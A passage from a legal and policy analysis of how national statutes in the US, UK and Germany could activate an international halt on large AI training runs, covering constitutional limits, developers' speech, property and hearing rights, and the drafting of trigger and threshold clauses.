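*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits which officials Congress can choose to make the activating decision. A 1985 law set yearly targets for the federal deficit. If the government was going to miss a target, the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, calculated the necessary spending cuts, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. The Supreme Court struck down this procedure 7–2 because Congress could remove the comptroller general from office. The Court reasoned that deciding what a statute requires in a particular case is part of executing the law, and that Congress can't control the person who does it.

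*Bowsher* rules out triggering a halt with a finding by Congress's own auditors. Congress cannot leave the finding to one of its committees either, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) requires it to pass a law to change people's legal rights. A developer challenging the halt would try to extend *Bowsher* to an international body, whose members the president does not appoint and cannot dismiss. The Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers would support that argument if the body's decision took direct effect in the United States, but they matter much less if the decision is only a condition for applying a US law, as the growers' vote was in *Currin*.

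Drafters can reduce the risk by requiring a presidential certification, so that an American official accountable to voters performs the act that changes the law. After the treaty body votes, the president confirms that the United States has received a valid decision, and the ban begins when he publishes that confirmation.

The certification should involve some real checking. In *Bowsher*, the Court struck down the 1985 deficit law even though it required the president's signature, which he had to give without changing the comptroller general's figures. The Court objected to Congress's control over the comptroller general, so the ruling does not forbid every automatic step, but a developer would use it to challenge a certification that the president had to sign without question. Letting him refuse for any reason would make the statute easier to defend in court but less reassuring to other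 governments. As a compromise, the statute could require him to certify the decision unless it failed to meet the treaty's own conditions. Congress could instead give the duty to a cabinet secretary, since courts are very reluctant to order a president to act.

The deficit law also let Congress approve the cuts by passing an ordinary law if a court rejected the main procedure, and Congress did so within weeks of the ruling. A halt statute could likewise name a second official to make the finding if a court ruled out the first.

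### The United Kingdom and the UN sanctions list

British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, so Parliament could let an international vote activate a ban on AI training if it said so clearly. Ministers would have difficulty imposing the ban under a general power such as the United Nations Act 1946. That act lets them make any order that seems "necessary or expedient" to carry out non-military measures the Security Council calls for. They must show the order to Parliament, but neither house votes on it.

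The UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010) concerned two orders made under that act to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists. The first let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, but the Security Council's resolution referred to people who commit or attempt terrorist acts and did not mention suspicion. The second applied automatically to everyone on a list kept by a Security Council committee. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010), the judges ruled unanimously against the first order and six to one against the automatic part of the second.

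The second order is more relevant to a halt because it gave an outside decision immediate effect. Hani Youssef was on the committee's list at another country's request. The British government had come to think he should not be and asked the committee to remove him, but the committee works by consensus and some members were not ready to agree, so his assets stayed frozen. A British court could not help him under the order, because the freeze depended only on whether his name was on the list. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, held that general words in a statute do not let ministers take away someone's basic rights without an effective way to challenge the decision. The politicians who passed the 1946 act had been thinking of sanctions against aggressive states.

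This was so even though the order did what the Security Council required. The European Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2008, when Yassin Kadi, another man on the list, successfully challenged the EU regulation that froze his assets.

A ban on all training above a published threshold should be easier to defend than the list, because a developer would know why the ban covered it and could dispute its compute figures in court. The same danger would arise if the treaty's technical body named particular data centres and British law closed them automatically. A halt act should therefore let a British court check whether the body had identified the right site.

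The Treasury asked the court to delay the effect of its ruling, and most of the judges refused. A judgment published by The National Archives says the court should not support a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Six days later, Parliament passed a temporary act to restore the suspicion-based freezes. A six-day gap in a halt would give the developer in the running example time for far more training than the draft treaty allows.

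### Germany's limits on delegated rules

Article 80 of Germany's Basic Law allows the federal parliament to authorise only the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to make binding rules. Parliament therefore could not use Article 80 to let a treaty body write rules for German companies. The authorising statute must also specify the content, purpose and scope of the power, and parliament must itself decide the most important questions about basic rights.

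Article 24 of Germany's Basic Law also lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute. The organisation's decisions could then bind companies directly, as many EU rules do. But the transfer can't override the constitution's core principles, and the Federal Constitutional Court checks the procedure closely. In 2020 it annulled Germany's approval of a European patent court because the Bundestag had passed it with only about 35 members present. The judges held that this EU-related transfer of power needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, so the Bundestag had to vote again.

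Criminal penalties in a German halt statute would need particular care. In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling because it let a ministry decide which breaches of EU rules were crimes. A halt statute that imposed prison sentences for breaking "the technical body's rules as amended" would have a similar defect.

The Bundestag could avoid most of these problems by writing the ban, the threshold and the penalties into the statute. A minister could revise the threshold within limits set by the statute. The ban would start when the federal government published the treaty body's decision, which resembles the alliance route in Article 80a. The statute would also need a deadline for publication, or the government could delay the halt by doing nothing, as Canada's cabinet could with the test-ban act.

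## Developers' rights to speech, property and a hearing

Even a ban that Congress has written in full can violate the rights of the developer it stops. The developer could claim that training a model is a form of speech, that the government must pay for the lost use of the chips, or that officials denied it a hearing. A judge who accepted the speech or hearing claim could suspend the order, and training could resume that day. A property claim is more likely to cost the government money than to stop the halt, because owners usually bring such claims in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally does not issue injunctions (Vann, 2023, *The Takings Clause of the Constitution*).

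### The argument that training is speech

In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A trial court in 1996 and an appeals court in 1999 accepted that source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only a machine reads, and it later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. Two other appeals courts then agreed that source code is expressive, but held that judges must also consider what the code does. One of them, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

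Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect model weights, which they liken to object code. On this view, a developer's right to explain how it trains a model does not necessarily include a right to train it.

Barthold (2026) argues more broadly in *AI + 1A*, written for the advocacy group TechFreedom, that an AI company makes editorial decisions when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and designs its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as editorial decisions. If he is right, a halt order would interrupt a developer's editorial work, much like an order to stop compiling an anthology.

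*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) puts more weight on users. It is hard to call a model's output the company's speech if nobody there could have predicted it, but users have their own rights to create and receive speech. Courts have not settled even this. The first court to face the question was "not prepared" to hold that a model's output is speech, and the case ended in a settlement, according to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

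The users' claim is weak against a halt because they could keep using existing models, and a right to read a model's output does not obviously include a right to have a company train a better one. The developer's editorial claim is stronger because the halt interrupts its own work. But six weeks into a training run, the developer has already made many of its choices about data, and much of the remaining work is computation.

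### The reply that a halt regulates computing

Government lawyers would answer that a halt limits how many operations a company's chips may perform, regardless of what the finished model would output. They could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bar the closure of an adult bookshop for prostitution on the premises. The closure would stop the sale of books, but the illegal activity had nothing to do with expression.

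The developer's best answer is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it. A model needs computing power roughly as a newspaper needs paper and ink, and a compute threshold also falls on a few large companies. The government would reply that Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a limit measured in FLOP applies equally to a model that writes essays and one that predicts the weather.

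The outcome depends on how a court classifies the halt:

| Classification | Standard of review | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct with no expressive element | Rational basis | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | Upheld |
| Conduct mixed with expression, under limits that ignore content | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | Probably upheld |
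| A restriction aimed at what models would say | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim and the least restrictive means | Doubtful |
| A ban on publishing research | The test for prior restraints | A direct, immediate and irreparable threat | Struck down for most research |

Intermediate scrutiny is the most likely standard for a training ban. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed the law burdened speech but applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about China collecting users' data was unrelated to the content of videos.

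Congress could easily make the halt harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. If it exempted medical models but not chatbots, a developer could argue that the ban depends on subject matter. Developers could make the same argument if officials justified the halt by pointing to propaganda or persuasive chatbots. Evidence that a system might escape human control or carry out cyberattacks would be a safer justification.

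The research restrictions in Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty are much harder to defend. Mark and Scher regard a scheme for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published, which courts presume unconstitutional. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case six months later because similar information had appeared elsewhere. The government would have at least as much trouble blocking a paper on cheaper training methods, because the paper's danger depends on what other people later build. Bans on teaching or publishing such methods therefore belong in a separate part of the statute, with a clause that keeps the training ban in force if a court strikes them down.

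According to Lawfare, a comment to the Commerce Department led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing model weights might implicate the First Amendment. A statute that only stopped training could avoid this dispute by not restricting the publication of existing models.

Reporting duties are easier to justify, but a developer could call them compelled speech. xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The judge refused to block the law but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to the Institute for Law & AI. To enforce a halt, inspectors would need facts about chips and training runs, but companies could provide these in confidence, so Congress would not have to require publication.

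### When a halt order requires payment

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The government almost always has to pay when it seizes or occupies property. If it only restricts how the owner may use the property, it usually doesn't have to pay, unless the restriction goes so far that a court calls it a taking.

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), about gold mines the government closed during the Second World War. In October 1942 the War Production Board gave mine operators seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty to stop everything except maintenance. It exempted small mines and let owners appeal for exceptional hardship. The order lasted almost 33 months. The mine owners won in the Court of Claims, and the government estimated it might owe $30 million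 to $60 million.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Burton reasoned that the government only wanted the mines to stop consuming equipment and labour, and that it had not occupied or used them and did not need the gold. Losing the most profitable use of property does not by itself entitle an owner to payment. He also thought temporary economic restrictions insignificant compared with the loss of life in war.

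Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the government wanted the mines idle and so "acquired all that it wanted" from them. The U.S. Supreme Court had already required payment for a coal mine that officials seized and ran in 1943 to avert a strike. Harlan thought an owner's payment should not depend on whether officials had planted a flag on the premises.

A halt resembles the gold-mine order because officials would want to stop the chips from being used for training, without using them themselves. But Burton relied heavily on the war, and judges might not extend his reasoning to a peacetime halt that could last for decades. They would more likely begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. Courts have since drawn three factors from the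 case: the economic effect on the owner, the interference with what investors could reasonably expect, and the character of the government's action. The owner lost, mainly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station and could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court applied this approach to temporary bans. The agency had frozen building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a development plan, and owners said their land had been worthless during that time. The Court refused to treat those 32 months as a separate piece of property. It said that on the owners' theory "every delay would become a total ban" (quoted by the law firm Honigman). The majority accepted that a ban of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism" (extract in *Land Use Moratoria*).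 Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, accepted that governments need not pay owners for ordinary planning delays, but he counted the ban as lasting nearly six years and thought that far too long to qualify (Rehnquist 2002, in *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*).

One part of the majority's reasoning applies poorly to AI chips. *It's About Time* notes that the land kept much of its value because owners could build on it later. But a chip that sits idle for five years may be nearly worthless. However, in a 1992 case about beachfront land, the Court said that owners of movable commercial property should expect new rules to reduce its value, perhaps to nothing. The Court was thinking mainly of goods for sale, so the remark helps the government but doesn't settle the matter.

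### A $10 billion cluster

Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a new cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents and the buildings around it. The following figures are assumptions:

- The chips have a useful life of five years.
- The company rents them out at $2 per chip per hour, which brings in $3.5 billion a year.
- Electricity costs $0.2 billion a year and other running costs are $0.3 billion, leaving $3 billion a year, or $15 billion over five years, before any discount for time.
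- If the government bans training, the company rents all its chips to customers who run existing models, but rents fall by a quarter.

| | No training, existing models still running | No power |
|---|---|---|
| Rent lost in six months | $0.44 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Electricity saved | None | $0.10 billion |
| Net loss | $0.44 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Share of five-year income | 3% | 11% |
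| Loss if the order lasts all five years | 29% | More than the whole income |

Under a training ban, the company is in much the same position as the owner of Grand Central, still able to use its property profitably but barred from a better use. A loss of 3% over six months would almost certainly not be a taking. In 2011 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these claims, found an 18% loss too small to be a taking in a case about landlords whom Congress had kept in a low-rent housing programme for about five years.

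Cutting the power for six months is a closer case, because the company cannot use the cluster at all. The government would probably still win if the court counted income over the chips' whole life, since the loss is below 18%. If the chips were already three years old, the same six months would cost 28% of their remaining income. A new cluster would lose half its lifetime income after about two years and three months without power, and Harlan's argument would then be hard to reject. Compensation for one cluster might then be about $1.65 billion for every six months.

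The weakest assumption is how far rents would fall. A worldwide halt would switch every training cluster to running existing models at the same time, and rents might collapse. If they fell by more than 43% for five years, the training ban alone would also cost the company over half its income.

Investors' expectations also matter. Someone who bought chips after Congress had passed a dormant halt statute would have had warning, although the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2001 that buying property under an existing restriction does not automatically rule out a claim. The character of the action would change if officials sent the cluster's electricity to another user. In 1931, the Court awarded compensation to a paper company because the government had diverted the company's share of Niagara's water to generate power for the First World War.

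A statute could let owners avoid a shutdown by accepting the draft treaty's monitoring. A company that refused would then have a much weaker claim. Congress could also promise to pay rent for long shutdowns that were not the owner's fault.

A developer that leases its chips has less property to claim compensation for. By the day of activation, the developer in the running example has spent about $200 million on computing time, but it keeps the half-trained model. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel plant's whole output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Court denied the customer compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. The developer might still sue the cloud company, so a halt statute needs a defence, like the one in the Defense Production Act, for companies that break leases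 to obey it.

Requiring data centres to admit inspectors could create a separate government duty to compensate the owners. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which Vann summarises, concerned a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a physical taking, however small the farmers' loss. Foreign inspectors stationed in a data centre would stay far longer. But the Court also said that a government may require access as a condition of a permit, which is another reason to require licences for large clusters.

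### What a hearing must cover, and when

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. Congress does not have to hear every developer before it passes a general ban. But when an official orders a named company to stop, the company may dispute the facts. It might say that the official miscounted its FLOP, that it does not control the cluster, or that the chips were only running an existing model.

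Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest in acting without more procedure. Waiting five days for a hearing would let the cluster in the running example perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 43 times the treaty's limit. A mistaken order that lasted five days would waste about $24 million of computing time. A court would almost certainly let officials stop the run before the hearing.

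A court would expect developers to get a prompt hearing after a halt order. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because an operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. In 1979 it had accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer without a prior hearing, but ruled against the state because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

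Officials would also have to disclose some of their evidence. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a naval site, and in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. In an emergency, the government could probably order the halt first and let the developer see the evidence and respond afterward, but a developer would cite *Ralls* against any order that gave no reasons.

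Mark and Scher consider the due-process risk negligible in a system that requires developers to get approval, but they want the law to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A halt carries more risk because it interrupts a run that the developer started lawfully.

### European rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the United Kingdom, the EU's member states and most of their neighbours. Article 1 of its First Protocol protects "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions. It distinguishes taking property, which normally requires compensation, from controlling its use, which requires a fair balance between the interests of the owner and the public. A training ban would be a control of use. The Convention's institutions in Strasbourg have given governments wide discretion over such controls. They rejected complaints from British companies after the government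 banned their business of removing meat from cattle heads during the BSE crisis. They also rejected a handgun dealer's claim after Britain banned handguns, because the right covers existing possessions and not future income.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a freedom to conduct a business. The Court of Justice lets governments limit this freedom broadly for the public good, if the limits have a basis in law and are proportionate. A developer could also rely on freedom of expression in both documents, although European courts would again mainly consider whether the restriction was proportionate. The EU and its members could more easily defend a ban with a fixed threshold and a reason for it than an order against a single company.

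Germany's exit from nuclear power shows how these rights can still cost a government money. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, officials in the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut its Biblis plant for three months. A court later held the order unlawful, partly because the officials had not heard RWE first. A few months after the shutdown, the federal parliament set closing dates for every reactor. In 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld that law, but it required compensation for some of the investments companies made after parliament extended the reactors' lives in 2010. A government that subsidised AI data centres and halted training a year later would risk a similar claim.

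### Claims under investment treaties

Many treaties let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration if it expropriates their property or treats them unfairly. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall used one to claim about €4.7 billion from Germany over its phase-out of nuclear power. It dropped the case in 2021 as part of a settlement that gave four companies about €2.4 billion. Arbitrators cannot normally force a state to let a reactor or a training run restart, but the prospect of a large award might make a smaller government hesitate to order a halt.

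In the running example, the American cloud company might bring a claim over its data centre abroad, and the developer's foreign investors might bring one against the United States. Both claims would depend on which countries have treaties with each other. If the data centre were in South Korea, that country's free-trade agreement with the United States would allow arbitration, but the arbitrators would have to accept an essential-security defence if South Korea invoked it. Many older treaties have no such rule.

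Investment tribunals often accept general safety measures. In 2016 one rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over cigarette packaging rules because the rules were a good-faith, non-discriminatory health measure. In 2015 another dismissed the company's claim against Australia because Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary once it could foresee the dispute. An AI company that reorganised itself after a halt became likely could lose for the same reason. Countries that join a halt could also agree that carrying it out does not breach their investment treaties with one another, but this would not bind investors from other countries.

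### Safeguards for each objection

| Objection | Safeguard in the statute | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The ban restricts speech | Count operations, make no exemptions by subject, and keep research bans in a severable part | Courts may still strike down the research bans |
| Reports are compelled speech | Limit them to facts about chips and training runs, and keep them confidential | Disputes over trade secrets |
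| The halt takes property | Let chips run existing models, offer monitoring instead of a shutdown, and pay rent for long shutdowns | Large claims if rents collapse |
| Inspectors occupy the site | Make access a condition of a licence for large clusters | Owners without a licence |
| The developer had no hearing | Give written reasons with the order and a hearing on the facts within five days, while the order stays in force | Disputes over classified evidence |
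| Foreign investors lost money | Apply the same rules to every owner, and settle treaty claims between the parties in advance | Investors from countries outside the halt |

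## How to write the trigger clause

A halt statute can include all of those safeguards and still have no effect on the day of activation if its trigger clause is vague or the official it names refuses to act.

### The five parts of the clause

The condition should be an event whose date is indisputable. "When an international halt takes effect" is too loose, because its date could be disputed. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, counts its three-year reviews from "entry into force", but its closing articles, where treaties usually state how many countries must ratify first, don't give a number. It is safer to name a single document, such as a written notice from the treaty's Director-General that the parties have activated the halt. The condition must also be able to occur before any harm does, unlike the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident to have already happened.

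The clause must then name the person who determines whether the condition is met and set a deadline for that decision. An official should be able to check the evidence within hours by confirming that the notice is genuine and meets the treaty's own rules.

Publication can be quick. Under the Federal Register Act, officials generally must file an order for public inspection before it can bind people who don't know about it, but they can file it before it is printed. An email to the developer and the cloud company would give them actual knowledge of the order within minutes.

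The last part of the trigger clause is the time between the finding and the prohibition. In one day, the cluster in the running example performs 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost nine times the draft treaty's limit. But that adds only 2.4% to a run already six weeks old, so allowing a few hours for an orderly shutdown would hardly change the finished model. A month would add about 70%, and other developers could use that time to complete smaller runs.

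### Three versions of the clause

Suppose the notice reaches the State Department at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

Under an **automatic trigger**, the ban applies six hours after formal notice arrives, so the developer must stop by 3 p.m. If the treaty's secretariat has miscounted a vote, or a hacker sent the notice, the developer loses about $4.8 million of computing time a day while lawyers work out who can withdraw a ban that no American official imposed. The notice might also never come, because the draft treaty requires consensus for every proactive decision of its Executive Council, and either the United States or China could therefore prevent activation. This version is also the hardest to defend in court, because no American official makes the finding.

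If the halt depends on presidential certification, a willing president could sign the same day, but one who spent ten days consulting advisers would allow another 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. A president might also certify without a valid notice, perhaps to hurt a company he dislikes, so the statute should require him to attach the notice and let a court examine it within days. If he does nothing, the halt never starts, and without a deadline he can prevent it without openly refusing.

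**The clause can trigger the halt on an expert finding unless Congress objects.** This suits a halt that depends on a technical judgement, such as whether a model has shown a dangerous ability. Congress used a similar method to close military bases. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list, the president accepted or rejected it as a whole, and the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against them within 45 days, which it never did.

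The cluster could perform another 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP during a 30-day objection period, so a ban on training should take effect as soon as the finding is made and end if Congress objects. Since *Chadha*, Congress can object only by passing legislation, which the president can veto. A president who wanted to keep a mistaken ban could do so with the support of just over a third of either chamber.

The objection period might also run out while Congress is in recess. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on AI because he thought China would overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But the House was going into recess from 17 September until after the elections on 3 November, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. If experts had made a finding on 18 September, a 30-day objection period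 would have ended without a House vote, unless Johnson recalled members. Counting only days when Congress is in session would fix this.

The panel might have too few members to act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, could not decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022 for that reason. A president who opposed a halt could leave the panel's seats empty.

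### When the president does not want a halt

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. President Trump replied, "whoever wins AI, wins", and dismissed the danger as "a hoax". According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), he also pointed out that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. So he was willing to give AI companies orders but not to slow the industry, and giving such a president more power would not produce a halt.

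A president with these views would probably veto a dormant halt statute, and Congress could override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The more likely problem is that one president signs the treaty and the statute, but a successor who opposes both is in office at activation. The successor could vote against activation in the Executive Council, refuse to certify it, or decline to enforce the ban.

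There is a serious case for letting the president refuse to start the halt. He may have intelligence that another party is cheating, and officials who resent a halt are unlikely to help foreign inspectors. But an unlimited right to refuse would not reassure other governments, so Congress could make the ban apply automatically after a set number of hours unless he publishes evidence that the notice is forged or invalid. A court could then test his claim.

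Enforcement is harder to secure. The sale-or-ban law on TikTok took effect automatically on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. Trump took office the next day, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and repeatedly extended that order. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after the attorney general assured them that they would not be liable. An AI developer would ask for the same assurance. Congress could weaken that assurance by letting state attorneys general sue and keeping penalties available long enough for a later administration to collect them. A cloud company might then stop a training run even if the president promised not to enforce the law.

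### Could a court order certification?

American courts can order an official to perform a duty that leaves no room for judgement. In 1838 the Supreme Court made the postmaster general pay a debt that Congress had told him to pay. Courts are much more cautious with presidents. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit found that President Nixon had unlawfully withheld a pay rise from federal workers, but it declared what the law required instead of ordering him to act. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about base closures, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a choice that Congress had left to the president's discretion.

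The closest precedent is a law that required the commerce secretary to certify any country whose citizens' fishing "diminishes the effectiveness" of the international whaling agreement. Certification automatically cut that country's fishing rights in American waters by at least half. In 1984 Japanese whalers exceeded a quota, but the secretary agreed not to certify Japan if it gave up commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued, and two courts ordered him to certify. The Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to four in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986). The Court was willing to hear the case despite the effect on foreign relations, but thought the law's wording let the secretary decide whether a breach was serious enough to require certification.

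A court could therefore probably order a cabinet secretary, though not a president, to certify a genuine notice if the statute left nothing else to decide. But it could do so only if someone with a concrete injury sued. A rival laboratory that had already stopped training might qualify, while a citizen worried about AI probably would not. The whaling case took almost twenty months. In that time the cluster could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 5,000 times the draft treaty's limit, so a deadline that starts the ban by default is more useful than a right to sue.

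### Waiting for the other side

Few legislatures would stop their own companies without some assurance that other countries will stop too. A reciprocity condition makes the ban depend on whether other countries have stopped. It has to specify which countries count and what proves that they have stopped.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before the next competitor did. China therefore has to be on the list from the first day, while most other countries could join later. If the clause required every country with a large data centre to stop first, any one of them could block the halt.

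The trigger must depend on proof that a government can obtain. Nobody can show that a country has no secret training run, and Barnett warns that governments may keep inspectors out of military data centres. If a country publishes an order that binds named companies, a foreign official can read it the same day. Reports from inspectors at the largest declared sites could follow within weeks.

Even a well-drafted condition can cause deadlock. If American law bans training once China has stopped, and Chinese law bans it once the United States has stopped, both can keep training indefinitely without breaking either law. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds the same problem in a mathematical model of two rival countries, where continued racing by both remains a stable outcome even when monitoring is cheap enough to support a joint pause.

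According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government has rejected a slowdown.

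One solution is to make each ban depend on the other country's legal commitment instead of its conduct. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among US states about presidential elections, takes effect once states with a majority of electoral votes have enacted it, and no state has to change its practice before then. Each country's halt statute could likewise require only that the other government has issued a binding order to halt at the same hour.

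Alternatively, one country could stop first for a limited time. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months. These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements, but they suggest that the leading country could stop and wait 30 days for proof without losing its lead.

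A legislature could also leave out any condition about other countries. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development in the United States and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. This approach avoids the deadlock but doesn't address Johnson's worry about China.

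### How the definitions age

Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a statute lay dormant for three years, a fixed compute threshold in it would therefore be 27 (3³) to 216,000 (60³) times too high.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP at the slow rate to exclude the same capabilities as on the day it passed. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could do that much training in 27 days, so the chip limit would need to fall too. At the fast rate, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which no government could enforce by watching data centres, because one H100 could reach it in under 80 minutes.

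| Threshold | Limit after three years | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ | Congress has decided everything | 27 to 216,000 times too loose |
| Indexed, divided by three each year | 3.7 × 10²² | Falls without anyone acting | Still 37 times too loose if methods improve tenfold a year |
| Delegated to a regulator | Whatever the regulator last set | Can follow the evidence | Fails if the regulator does nothing, and is easier to challenge in court |

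A regulator would need a method for setting the compute threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using a broad set of capability tests. When a new model matches the best earlier scores with less compute, the regulator lowers the threshold, leaving a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They don't trust such tests to trigger a pause directly, since a test can miss a danger that nobody thought to look for. For urgent changes, the regulator could follow the draft treaty, which lets its Director-General alter a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval.

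The best choice is probably an index that a regulator can adjust within fixed bounds, so that the limit still falls if the regulator is slow or hostile. The index should stop when the halt begins, because restrictions on research are supposed to slow improvement in methods.

Other definitions also become outdated. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training or also later training and the computing used to run the model. That choice matters more as developers improve models by letting them run longer on each problem, because a limit on training does not cover that computing. The statute should also count computing at every site that contributes to one model, which the cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 did not do. The H100-equivalent should stay useful for longer, because the draft defines it as a fixed speed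 that will still apply after companies stop selling the chip.

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative text below assumes that section 2 of the statute contains the ban and that the treaty, like MIRI's draft, has a Director-General and a technical body.

| Illustrative text | Note |
|---|---|
| **(a) Condition.** Section 2 applies if the Secretary of State receives written notice from the Director-General that the parties have activated the halt agreement of [date]. The notice must include a published order by the People's Republic of China that stops training above the limit no later than section 2 does. | The condition is a document with a date. It requires a Chinese order, not proof of Chinese conduct, so neither country has to stop first. |
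| **(b) Finding.** Within 12 hours the Secretary shall certify the notice or publish evidence that it is forged or does not satisfy paragraph (a). If the Secretary does neither, the notice takes effect as if certified. | The Secretary has nothing to weigh, so a court could order certification. The last sentence deals with a silent executive. It is also the part a court is most likely to strike down, so it should be severable. |
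| **(c) Publication.** The Secretary of Commerce shall immediately file the notice for public inspection and send it to every registered operator. Failure to do so does not excuse anyone who knows that the notice has taken effect. | An official can't protect a developer by delaying publication if the developer already knows. |
| **(d) Start.** Once the notice takes effect, no one may begin a training run above the limit. Anyone already conducting one shall stop within six hours. | In the example, the run ends by 3 a.m. on Tuesday at the latest. The 18 hours add less than 2% to it. |
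| **(e) Proof.** Section 2 ceases to apply after 30 days unless the technical body has reported that its inspectors entered the ten largest declared data centres in China and found no training above the limit. | The report comes from the treaty body, so a reluctant president can't end the halt by withholding a certificate. The treaty would have to stop either government from vetoing the report. |
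| **(f) Limit.** The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, divided by three for each full year between enactment and activation. The regulator may raise or lower the result by up to ten times after publishing test results, but never above 10²⁴. | After three years the limit is 3.7 × 10²² FLOP if the regulator does nothing. The upper bound keeps the statute at least as strict as the draft treaty's main training limit. |

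## How to write the duration and termination clauses

The trigger clause sets the ban's first deadline, because section 2 of the statute lapses after 30 days unless inspectors have reported from China. The legislature must also decide what happens after that. Developers may resume training while the danger remains if the ban expires on a fixed date, but without a workable way to end it, officials may keep control of an industry long after the reason for the halt has gone.

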